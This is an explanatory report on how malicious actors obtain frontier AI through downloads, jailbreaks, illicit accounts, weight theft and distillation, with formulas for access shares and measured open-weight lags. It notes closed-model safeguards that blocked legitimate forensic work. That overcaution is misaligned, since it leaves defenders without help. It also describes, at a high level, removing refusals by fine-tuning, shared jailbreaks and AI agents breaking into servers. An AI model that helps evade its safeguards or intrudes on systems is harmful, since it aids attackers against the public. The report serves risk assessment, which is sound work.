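# How many malicious actors can use frontier AI: open weights, jailbreaks, model theft and the estimation of access

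## Malicious actors, frontier models and the routes between them

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Most people use them for ordinary work, but a few want help with things such as breaking into a company's network or producing a biological weapon. A malicious actor is any person, group or state that intends to use AI to cause serious harm. How much harm these actors could do depends on what the models are capable of and whether the actors can get access to them. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Others run the model on their own servers, sell access to it and try to block dangerous requests, so an actor who wants the strongest model has to get around the blocks, steal the model or copy it. Companies decide what to release, and governments decide what to regulate, based partly on their view of what share of malicious actors gets access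 and whether that share is growing.

### Weights, and what it means to publish them

The core of an AI model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model produces useful output. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Copying the weights is cheap, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers or on a rented cloud machine. They can also train the model further, which is known as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can change which requests the model will answer.

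An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service run by its developer or by a provider the developer has licensed. People often call open-weight models "open source", although their developers usually keep the training data and training code private. Many open-weight models also come with a licence that forbids certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) consider such terms hard to enforce and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

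A company can keep a model entirely to itself, offer it only inside an app, let other people's software send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it on the company's machines. The company keeps the weights in all of these cases, and misuse becomes a different problem once someone outside the company has them. The strongest model at a given time may not be available to the public at all. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company held back from general release because of cybersecurity concerns. Bengio and colleagues estimate that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so an actor who relies on downloads is usually some months behind the frontier.

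Publishing weights lets researchers and small companies build on models they could not afford to train, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used open-weight models for part of its investigation after OpenAI's AI agents broke into its servers, because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the forensic work as an attack. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

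### Which safeguards survive a download

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, and what matters about each of them is where it sits.

Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model learns less of it, and can train the model to refuse harmful requests. Both safeguards remain when someone downloads the weights, but the new owner can undo them by fine-tuning the model on the material the developer left out or on answers to the requests it was trained to refuse.

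The other safeguards run on the company's servers. Filters, which are usually separate programs, check each request and each answer. Staff and automated systems monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. The company can ask for identification, ban a customer, quickly tighten a filter when someone finds a new way around it, or withdraw the model altogether. Zhang notes that an open-weight developer gives up all these interventions on release. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can add its own filters, but a customer who dislikes them can run the same model elsewhere.

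Withdrawing an open-weight model after release is only partly effective. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair copies already in circulation, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix it for every user at once.

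Running a model on its own servers also lets the operator see what people do with it. CBS News reported in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that Anthropic had seen the conversations, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. No one has equivalent records for a model running on a private machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the difficulty of tracking real-world spread and use among the main obstacles to managing open-weight models. Known cases of misuse will therefore tend to involve closed models, whichever kind malicious actors prefer.

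### Four classes of actor

Developers describe the people they worry about in very different terms. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve companies. On biological and similar weapons, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, a small coding-AI company, is far more specific about cyberattacks and describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies mention "terrorists" or "well-resourced" actors without further detail, and several don't describe any actor. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have published little on the subject.

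Most of the malicious actors these policies address are lone individuals, criminal groups, terrorist groups or states. For hacking, at least, there are rough figures on how many of each exist and what they can spend. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, use a five-step scale of attackers from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and add head counts from their own survey.

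**Lone individuals** are by far the most numerous malicious actors. The survey gives about a million hobbyist hackers, who can each put a few days and $1,000 into an operation, and between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professionals, who can each put in several weeks and $10,000. One person can do a lot with current models. Lawfare reports that OALABS Research found a single hacker had used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies.

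**Criminal groups** want money, so *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of secret tampering with AI models, considers them unlikely to attempt such sabotage when ransomware, data theft or stealing a model's weights pays better. They can also supply other people. Underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A well-known criminal group might have ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million.

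**Terrorist groups** want casualties or disruption and mostly have fewer resources. Only the well-resourced ones reach the same step of the scale as the big criminal gangs. Halstead and Righetti count between 100 and 1,000 organisations on that step in total, including industrial spies. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that developers, in their model reports, and government risk teams now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

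**States** fill the top two steps. On the lower one, 10 to 50 states, such as North Korea and Iran, can each assign a hundred people and $10 million to an operation for a year. On the higher one, about five, including the US, China and Russia, can each assign a thousand people and up to $1 billion over several years.

These counts should be treated with caution. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. The scale ranks actors by what they could do, whether or not they intend harm. It also measures hacking ability, so a trained virologist with no computing skills would rank near the bottom. Zhang proposes six separate attributes, including technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, money and time, because an actor can be strong in one and weak in another. Still, the orders of magnitude are informative. Lone individuals outnumber all the groups and states together by roughly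 a thousand to one. A percentage that counts every malicious hacker equally therefore reflects almost entirely individuals, even though states carried out the major worm attacks of recent years.

### Five routes to a capable model

The simplest route is to download an open-weight model. Two other routes, jailbreaks and illicit accounts, use a closed model through its developer's service. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. An illicit account is one the actor should not have, for example because it belongs to somebody else or rests on a false identity. The last two routes, theft of the weights and distillation, give the actor a model they can run themselves. Distillation means training a model on a closed model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same ability.

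| Route | What the actor obtains | Who can still stop them | Can anyone revoke the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | The weights of an open-weight model, to run and change at will | The developer, before release; afterwards, hosting platforms can remove the file, which mainly hinders casual users | No |
| Jailbreak | Harmful answers from a closed model, for as long as the jailbreak works | The developer or licensed provider, with filters, monitoring and bans | Yes, for future requests; the actor keeps the answers already given |
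| Illicit account | Use of a closed model with its safeguards still in place | The developer or licensed provider, with identity checks, monitoring and bans | Yes, one account at a time; the actor may open another |
| Theft of weights | The weights of a closed model, free of the developer's filters and monitoring | The developer's security staff, before the theft; afterwards, hardly anyone | No |
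| Distillation | A separate model with part of the closed model's ability | The developer or licensed provider, while the actor is still collecting outputs | The account, yes; the new model, no |

Actors can combine these routes. A banned user needs a new account before trying another jailbreak, and distillation takes so many answers that it may require many accounts. Bengio and colleagues warn that an open-weight model can help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed models, since they can study the open one at length without being monitored. One actor's success can also give others access. If a state stole a model and its copy leaked, or if a company distilled a model and published the result, people with no skill at theft or distillation could download it.

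The routes also differ in how access changes over time. A downloaded or stolen model gets no more capable unless the actor improves it, while frontier models keep advancing. An actor who keeps a working jailbreak or account gets those advances when other users do, but can lose all access within hours.

Model theft is the least documented route. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers. The security standards that companies set themselves vary widely.

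### Why access matters to an estimate of risk

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. They included a very rare kind of attack code that could take over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Within two months the code had appeared in two computer worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread from machine to machine, destroying or locking up data. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. They read the episode as a natural experiment showing that some people were already willing to launch such attacks but had lacked the tool.

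Risk models express this kind of reasoning as multiplication. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack from the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a success does. They then ask how AI changes each number. Access is not a factor of its own in this scheme. It has to hide inside the others, chiefly the number of actors, and the nine cybersecurity experts whom the team consulted disagreed much more about quantities of that sort than about the probabilities. (Some of that is arithmetic, since a probability cannot exceed one and a head count can be anything.)

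Pulling access out makes its role plain. For one class of actor and one type of attack:

$$\text{able attackers} = N \times w \times a \times s$$

Here *N* is the number of people or groups in the class, *w* the fraction willing to attack, *a* the fraction of those who can get the harmful help they want from a capable model (loosely, the access share), and *s* the fraction of those who could then carry the attack out. If the true value of *a* is a tenth of what the modeller assumed, the result is ten times too high even if the other terms are correct.

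Halstead and Righetti's survey can illustrate the calculation. It described a future in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write attack code like the NSA's, given three months of full-time effort. If those hackers are the 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals on the scale, between 2,500 and 25,000 people could do it, regardless of how many would want to. This range reflects the survey's default that developers release the model open-weight with no safeguards, which sets *a* at one. If only a tenth of these hackers could get the AI's help, the range would fall to between 250 and 2,500.

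Multiplying the separate averages can understate the risk because the fractions are not independent. Anyone skilled enough to get round a safeguard is probably also better at the attack itself, so the tenth of hackers who can do so might include well over a tenth of the dangerous ones. The number of attackers also matters more for some questions than for others. If a thousand able attackers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Halving the number of attackers halves the expected number of disasters, but only lowers the chance of at least one to 39%.

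Survey respondents also considered what would change if the developer kept the same model closed, behind refusals and other protections. The median respondent expected less risk than under unrestricted release. Respondents noted that the protections would mainly hold back less skilled actors, and they disagreed widely about how much difference the protections would make.

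## What a share of access measures

In the calculation of able attackers, access was a single number, *a*. People usually make claims about that number in ordinary language, for instance that most malicious actors can now use frontier AI. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about such a claim, because they have different actors, models or amounts of effort in mind.

For a stated population of *N* actors, the access share is

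$$A(c,t,e)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i(c,t,e)$$

where $x_i$ equals 1 if actor *i* can use an AI system of ability *c* or higher, at date *t* and with no more than effort *e*, without effective refusal. Otherwise $x_i$ equals 0. The level *c* is the capability threshold, and *e* covers both time and money. The earlier *a* is this share for the people who are willing to attack, at the effort they are prepared to make.

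"Effective refusal" includes both outright refusals and answers that safeguards leave too vague to be useful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Calculating an access share requires choosing a cut-off on a scale like this.

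The threshold *c* should be defined by a task. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, such as its accuracy on a test, from its capabilities, the real problems it can solve. Performance tends to improve steadily, while a capability may appear abruptly, so two models with similar test scores can differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. The field matters too, because a model can lead at searching and browsing the web while trailing in virology. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, led all others at web search and browsing when it came out in January 2026.

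### Choosing the population

Suppose 1,000 people intend to use AI for a cyberattack, and 50 of them are skilled programmers. If 45 of the skilled programmers and 105 of the others can get the help they want, the access share is 15% among everyone who intends harm and 90% among the skilled. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the worked examples below.) The 90% figure is more useful if the other 950 people could never finish the attack even with AI's help. But if AI can make up for their lack of skill, leaving them out would miss most of the new danger.

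Published taxonomies of threat actors offer ready-made populations, but they divide people differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts attackers by kind: criminal groups organised as service providers, state-sponsored groups, hacktivists, insiders and, increasingly, automated actors. STIX, a standard format for sharing intelligence on cyber threats, has twelve types of actor, seven roles and seven levels of sophistication. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the EU's code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, defines one class, "non-state external threats", as having about the same staff, time and budget as the well-known criminal group on RAND's scale.

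Even the same word can refer to different people. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In OpenAI's safety policy, as Zhang quotes it, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A larger share of the second group would probably have access, even on the same day and with the same models.

Zhang proposes six attributes in place of such labels, each with four or five tiers, which allows 12,500 profiles. One of the two worked profiles is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for several months with a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a five-person criminal gang with rented computers, up to $1 million and about a week. Both might count as "moderately capable", but the graduate mostly needs help with planning, while the gang needs knowledge about its targets. Zhang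 argues that evaluations cannot be compared when their actors are unstated or different, and the same is true of access shares.

Some attributes that could be used to define a population largely determine access. On Zhang's scale of technical sophistication, people in the second tier can run a model themselves, and people in the fourth can alter its weights. The share of fourth-tier actors who can use an open-weight model without its refusals is therefore close to 100% by definition. If the population is defined by motive, money or scientific training instead, the share has to be estimated from evidence.

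### Heads or damage

The formula counts a bored teenager and a military intelligence agency equally. The EU code lists "asymmetric impact" among the features that contribute to systemic risk, meaning that a few actors can cause harm out of proportion to their number. To allow for that, one can weight each actor by $d_i$, the yearly damage that actor would be expected to do with access:

$$A_d(c,t,e)=\frac{\sum_i d_i\,x_i(c,t,e)}{\sum_i d_i}$$

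Suppose 999 individuals would each do $10,000 of damage a year and one group would do $90 million. If only the group has access, the share with access is 0.1% by number of actors and 90% by damage. If only the individuals have access, it is 99.9% by number of actors and 10% by damage.

Weighting actors by damage is closer to what a risk assessment needs, but it depends on the quantities experts disagree about most. An analyst also can't just scale up the damage each kind of actor does today, because Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of cyberattack and found no uniform pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more. A workable compromise is to report the share of actors with access separately for each class, counting each actor equally, and to estimate damage elsewhere in the risk model.

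### How much effort to allow

A determined actor with enough time and money can get almost anything, so an access share with no limit on effort approaches 100%. Clymer and colleagues show how to measure that effort. A developer pays a red team, people who try to get round its safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of dangerous requests. For each member, the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent, adding time for every account it would have banned.

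The next step is to convert those hours into risk. Let *r* be the number of dangerous requests an attacker makes, *Q* the number they would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards *r* times. Then

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of a successful attack, after a given amount of time, without and with safeguards. In words, safeguards leave the attacker's path unchanged and make it longer. Someone who needs 30 answers at three a day would take 10 days with an unprotected model. If evasion adds 40 days, the same person needs 50. At an allowance of two weeks that person has no access, and at three months they do.

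The method also requires an estimate of how long different people would persist, which Clymer and colleagues call a "willingness to pay" distribution. If 20% of a population would keep going for at least 50 days, 20% have access in the sense that matters for an attack. All this describes a hypothetical developer, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

Some evidence shows how much time and money real attackers use. Zhang cites an American database in which one in five of the 272 terrorism cases with usable dates took ten days or less to plan. Another study looked at forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, and nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. These cases predate current AI, but they suggest that assuming three months and $1 million, as Magic's policy does for its computer science student, would overstate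 access for most terrorists. That assumption might be about right for a successful ransomware gang.

### Nominal and effective access

Nominal access means being able to obtain a model or an account. The formula measures effective access, which means being able to get the harmful help one wants. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish available models from accessible ones. They divide accessibility into resources (chips, hosting, money), usability (whether a person can operate the model) and utility (whether it does what the person needs, for instance in their language). When they wrote, the chips needed to run Meta's largest Llama model on-premises cost at least $200,000, though renting was often easier.

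Almost anyone with an internet connection has nominal access to open-weight models, and almost anyone in a country the companies serve can open an account for a closed one. The nominal share is therefore near 100% for both, and an analyst can learn little about either from it. Effective access can differ greatly between them, and it can rise without any new release. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a well-designed interface makes both open and closed models easier to use for malicious people with poor computer skills.

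*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, maps risks against a gradient that runs from tightly restricted models to fully open ones. The gradient ranks ways of releasing a model but doesn't measure what share of any group has access. The same release might give effective access to most professional hackers but very few would-be poisoners.

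### A fixed level of danger or a moving frontier

"Can malicious actors use frontier AI?" combines two questions. One is how many people can reach a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The other is how many can reach whatever level the best models have at the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the corresponding policy aims fixed-capability targets and frontier targets. She considers bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure fixed-capability problems, since a model that can help a novice black out a power grid is no less dangerous because a better one exists.

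Pilz and colleagues express the distinction mathematically, in a form adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). They write a model's performance as $p=f_t(i)$, where *i* is the money spent on computing to train it and $f_t$ improves each year as chips and methods do. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance therefore falls over time, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, which is the rise in the performance that a fixed amount of spending buys. Big spenders benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead while everyone else reaches levels they couldn't reach before. The model is about who can train AI, but the same reasoning applies to who can use it, so malicious actors can gain access to a dangerous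 level of ability without getting any closer to the frontier.

For the moving question, write $c^*(t)$ for the ability of the best model in existence at date *t*. Taken strictly, the share is $A(c^*(t),t,e)$, and an open-weight model contributes nothing to it unless it is the best in the world or level with the best. People who describe open-weight models as "near the frontier" have some tolerance in mind, and they need to state it. With a tolerance of $\tau$ months the share becomes

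$$A(c^*(t-\tau),\,t,\,e)$$

which counts any model at least as good as the best one of $\tau$ months ago. If open-weight models trail by eight months, none of them count at a tolerance of six months, and the leading ones all count at twelve. A researcher could report two completely different shares from the same data.

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this excludes any model even slightly behind the most advanced ones, so a model can drop out of the category when a stronger one appears, without having become any safer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) instead holds the capability fixed and discusses how to reduce the harm from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability".

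The share also depends on whether "in existence" includes models the public cannot use. If it does, a company can push the share close to zero by withholding its best model, because malicious actors cannot download that model or open an account to try a jailbreak. They would have to steal the weights or, if the company has let selected organisations use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, get in through one of those organisations.

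The moving question may matter even where the danger is fixed, because defenders with the best models could find and repair software flaws before attackers with older models exploit them, or develop vaccines against whatever an older model can help to design. Toner thinks this argument works to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, in which case a better model would help the defender less. The argument seems strongest for hacking, where attacker and defender compete directly over the same software, though somebody still has to install the repairs. Toner treats the delay between the frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which to prepare. On her view, the moving question is mainly useful for judging how much warning there is, while the fixed question is the one to use for judging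 whether the danger has arrived.

### Combining the routes: an invented example

Take a group of 1,000 malicious actors and a threshold that the best downloadable model just meets. Suppose that 70% of them can use that model effectively, 10% can jailbreak a closed model that meets the threshold and 2% can use stolen weights. No one has measured these figures.

The share with access by at least one route depends on how much the routes overlap. If everyone who can jailbreak can also use the download, and everyone with stolen weights can do both, the share is 70%. If no actor can use more than one route, it is 70 + 10 + 2 = 82%. If the routes are independent, so that being able to use one doesn't change the chance of being able to use another, the fraction with no access is 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 26.5%, which leaves 73.5% with access.

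Now raise the threshold above the best downloadable model, and suppose that the closed and stolen models still meet it.

| How the routes overlap | Threshold within reach of a download | Threshold above the best download |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | 70% | 10% |
| Independent | 73.5% | 11.8% |
| No overlap | 82% | 12% |

Changing the overlap moves the estimate by at most 12 percentage points, while changing the threshold moves it by at least 60. Overlap would matter much more if several routes were of similar size. Three routes that each reach 40% of actors would together reach 40% if nested and 78% if independent. But as long as downloads dominate, whether most malicious actors have access depends mostly on *c*.

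Weighting actors by damage could cancel much of the fall. Suppose the 20 actors with stolen weights are states that could do half of the group's total damage, and the other half is divided equally among the remaining 980. In the nested case at the higher threshold, the share is still 10% if each actor counts equally, but about 54% if actors are weighted by damage.

The routes are unlikely to be independent, because skill and money help with all of them. People who can use one route are therefore more likely to be able to use another, which lowers the combined share from the 73.5% calculated under independence towards 70%. The nesting is probably incomplete, because a person who cannot set up a model at home may still be able to copy a jailbreak into a chat window. Records of actual misuse would understate the overlap in ability, because someone with a good enough downloaded model has little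 reason to attempt a jailbreak, so each actor tends to appear under only one route.

The actors are also not independent of each other. Clymer and colleagues assume for simplicity that each attempt is independent, but acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. They point out that people with no harmful intentions may find and share a universal jailbreak, which would then work for many malicious users at once. In one of their simulations, such a jailbreak appears and risk exceeds the acceptable level three months later. A yearly average can hide an event like this. If 2% of a group have access for eleven months and 98% in the twelfth, the average is 10%, the same as if 10% had access all year.

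### Cases that strain the definition

The access share measures what people can do, so it includes an actor who could get past a model's safeguards in a week but never tries, perhaps because she assumes they work or fears that the company will report her. Her reluctance should be counted in either the fraction willing to attack or the distribution of how long people would persist. Lowering both the access share and the willing fraction because of her would count her reluctance twice. But leaving it out would ignore deterrence, which may be a large part of what safeguards achieve. Deterrence can also disappear quickly, because once somebody publishes the method, the week of work she would never have started takes only a few minutes.

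Criminal service providers make it hard to count actors. Suppose one group in a population of 1,000 has a working jailbreak and sells its use to 300 others. The share with access is 0.1% if we count only the group and 30.1% if we also count its customers. The customers meet the definition if they can put their own requests to the model and get answers, and the price counts as part of their effort. If they only buy finished malicious software, they do not use the model, and the damage they do should count toward the provider's weight $d_i$. The customers' access is also fragile because it depends on the provider. Zhang, like cybersecurity analysts, distinguishes infrastructure that an attacker owns from infrastructure that an intermediary owns. One arrest or one repaired flaw could take the share from 30.1% to zero, whereas 301 actors with their own downloaded copies would keep them.

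The hardest case may be a model that helps with nine of the ten steps in an attack. Murray and colleagues break cyberattacks into steps and estimate the chance of getting through each. Their models suggest that AI helps most with three of the fourteen tactics they consider, including breaking into the target's system. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps and an unaided attacker has a 50% chance at each, so about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A model that makes nine of the steps certain raises the chance of success to 50%. If the attacker's chance at the remaining step is only 1%, the same model raises overall success from about one in 51,000 to one in 100. The model multiplies the chance of success by 512 in both cases, but the second attacker is still unlikely to succeed.

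Whether this model meets the threshold therefore depends on who is using it. Zhang's microbiology graduate may already have the laboratory skill that the tenth step requires, in which case help with the other nine is enough. A novice with the same model and the same jailbreak would still be unable to complete that step. A threshold defined as "enough to take a person with this training through the whole attack" covers both cases, but it requires a different *c* for each population.

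## How far downloadable models trail the frontier

Whether a downloaded model counts as frontier AI depends on how many months it trails the best closed models and how long a lag one is willing to accept. Most 2026 estimates of this open-weight lag fall between three and seven months. They differ even for a single model, because they depend on the test used and on several choices in the calculation.

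### How to calculate a lag

The basic method matches an open-weight model to a closed model with the same score and subtracts the release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the rule

$$L = D - T$$

where *D* is the open-weight model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March. The difference is 103 days, or 3.4 months.

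Open and closed models rarely score exactly the same, so measuring the lag requires a rule for what counts as catching up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, re-estimates its index many times on resampled test results and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 151.6 on this index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6's score has an uncertainty range of about 11 points, so it could easily count as level under Epoch's rule despite scoring about 2 points lower. The average lag on Epoch's index for early 2026 is four months under this rule and six months if the open model must score strictly higher.

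The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. After an open model comes out, its lag behind the frontier grows by a month every month until a better open model replaces it. If a new leading open model arrives every *m* months and each starts $L_0$ months behind, the average lag over time is $L_0 + m/2$. A lag of four months at release and a new leader every two months would give an average of five months. Epoch averages over every day in its period, while the British and American government institutes compare release dates. A malicious actor who looks for the best downloadable model on an arbitrary day should expect the average lag, not the lag at release.

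Developers can also announce a model before they publish its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners and then published the weights. A lag calculated using the announcement date is therefore two weeks too short for anyone who needs the weights.

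### Lag and gap after a jump

The lag is a delay in months, and it can shrink while the gap in ability widens. If $c^*(t)$ is again the ability of the best model at date *t*, an open-weight model with a lag of *L* months is behind by

$$G(t) = c^*(t) - c^*(t-L)$$

When the frontier advances at a steady *g* points a month, the gap is *gL*, so it rises and falls with the lag. When progress is uneven, the lag can fall while the gap rises. Suppose closed models gain 2 points a month and the best open model is six months behind, so the gap is 12 points. Then a closed model appears that is 20 points above the trend. Soon afterwards, a new open model matches the closed frontier of four months earlier, before the jump. The lag has fallen from six months to four, but the gap has risen from 12 points to 28, of which 8 come from four months of ordinary progress and 20 from the jump.

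*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking tests and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. If open models kept following the old trend six months behind, they would reach Mythos Preview's level about 13 months after its release. The AISI study reports a lag of four months because it matches GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, to closed models from February, before the jump.

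The lag also can't be calculated for abilities that no open model has reached. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, two closed OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI reported no results for open-weight models on this network, so we know when closed models showed this ability but have no date for an open model matching it. Published lags therefore cover only abilities that open models have already matched,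 which probably makes the typical lag look shorter than it is.

### The UK study of July 2026

AISI's study was its first public measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The institute compared two candidates for the most capable open-weight model, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

Each narrow task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what compiled software does or breaking cryptography. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to make historical comparisons. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.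 GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI reports one in detail, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours by AISI's estimate. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even at release. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular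 step or because they could not keep a long plan going.

AISI concluded that open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The evidence for this narrowing is thin because the older tests are unpublished, the new ones cover only two models, and the two estimates overlap. V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones, a cyber range, also falls outside the new estimate. The model did worse than a second-rank model from seven months earlier, so it must trail the best by more than seven months. The new estimate therefore fits GLM-5.2 on both narrow tasks and cyber ranges, but V4-Pro only on narrow tasks. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them.

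The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures don't account for how much a model achieves with its tokens, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models solved every time. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

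The ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes them easier to attack than a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks its results probably underestimate them slightly. It also cautions against applying the results to other fields or assuming that open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

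### General ability

Epoch AI's general index combines results from many tests, of which hacking is only a small part. In October 2025, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. Its estimate for 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months. The general lag grew slightly over roughly the period in which the hacking lag reported by AISI shrank.

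A one-month change is small compared with the two months that depend on Epoch's matching rule. The gap in points grew from 7 in the earlier analysis to 8 in the later one, but this is also weak evidence of a trend, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as new results come in. In 2025 it described 7 points as roughly the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. By May 2026 those models were less than 3 points apart.

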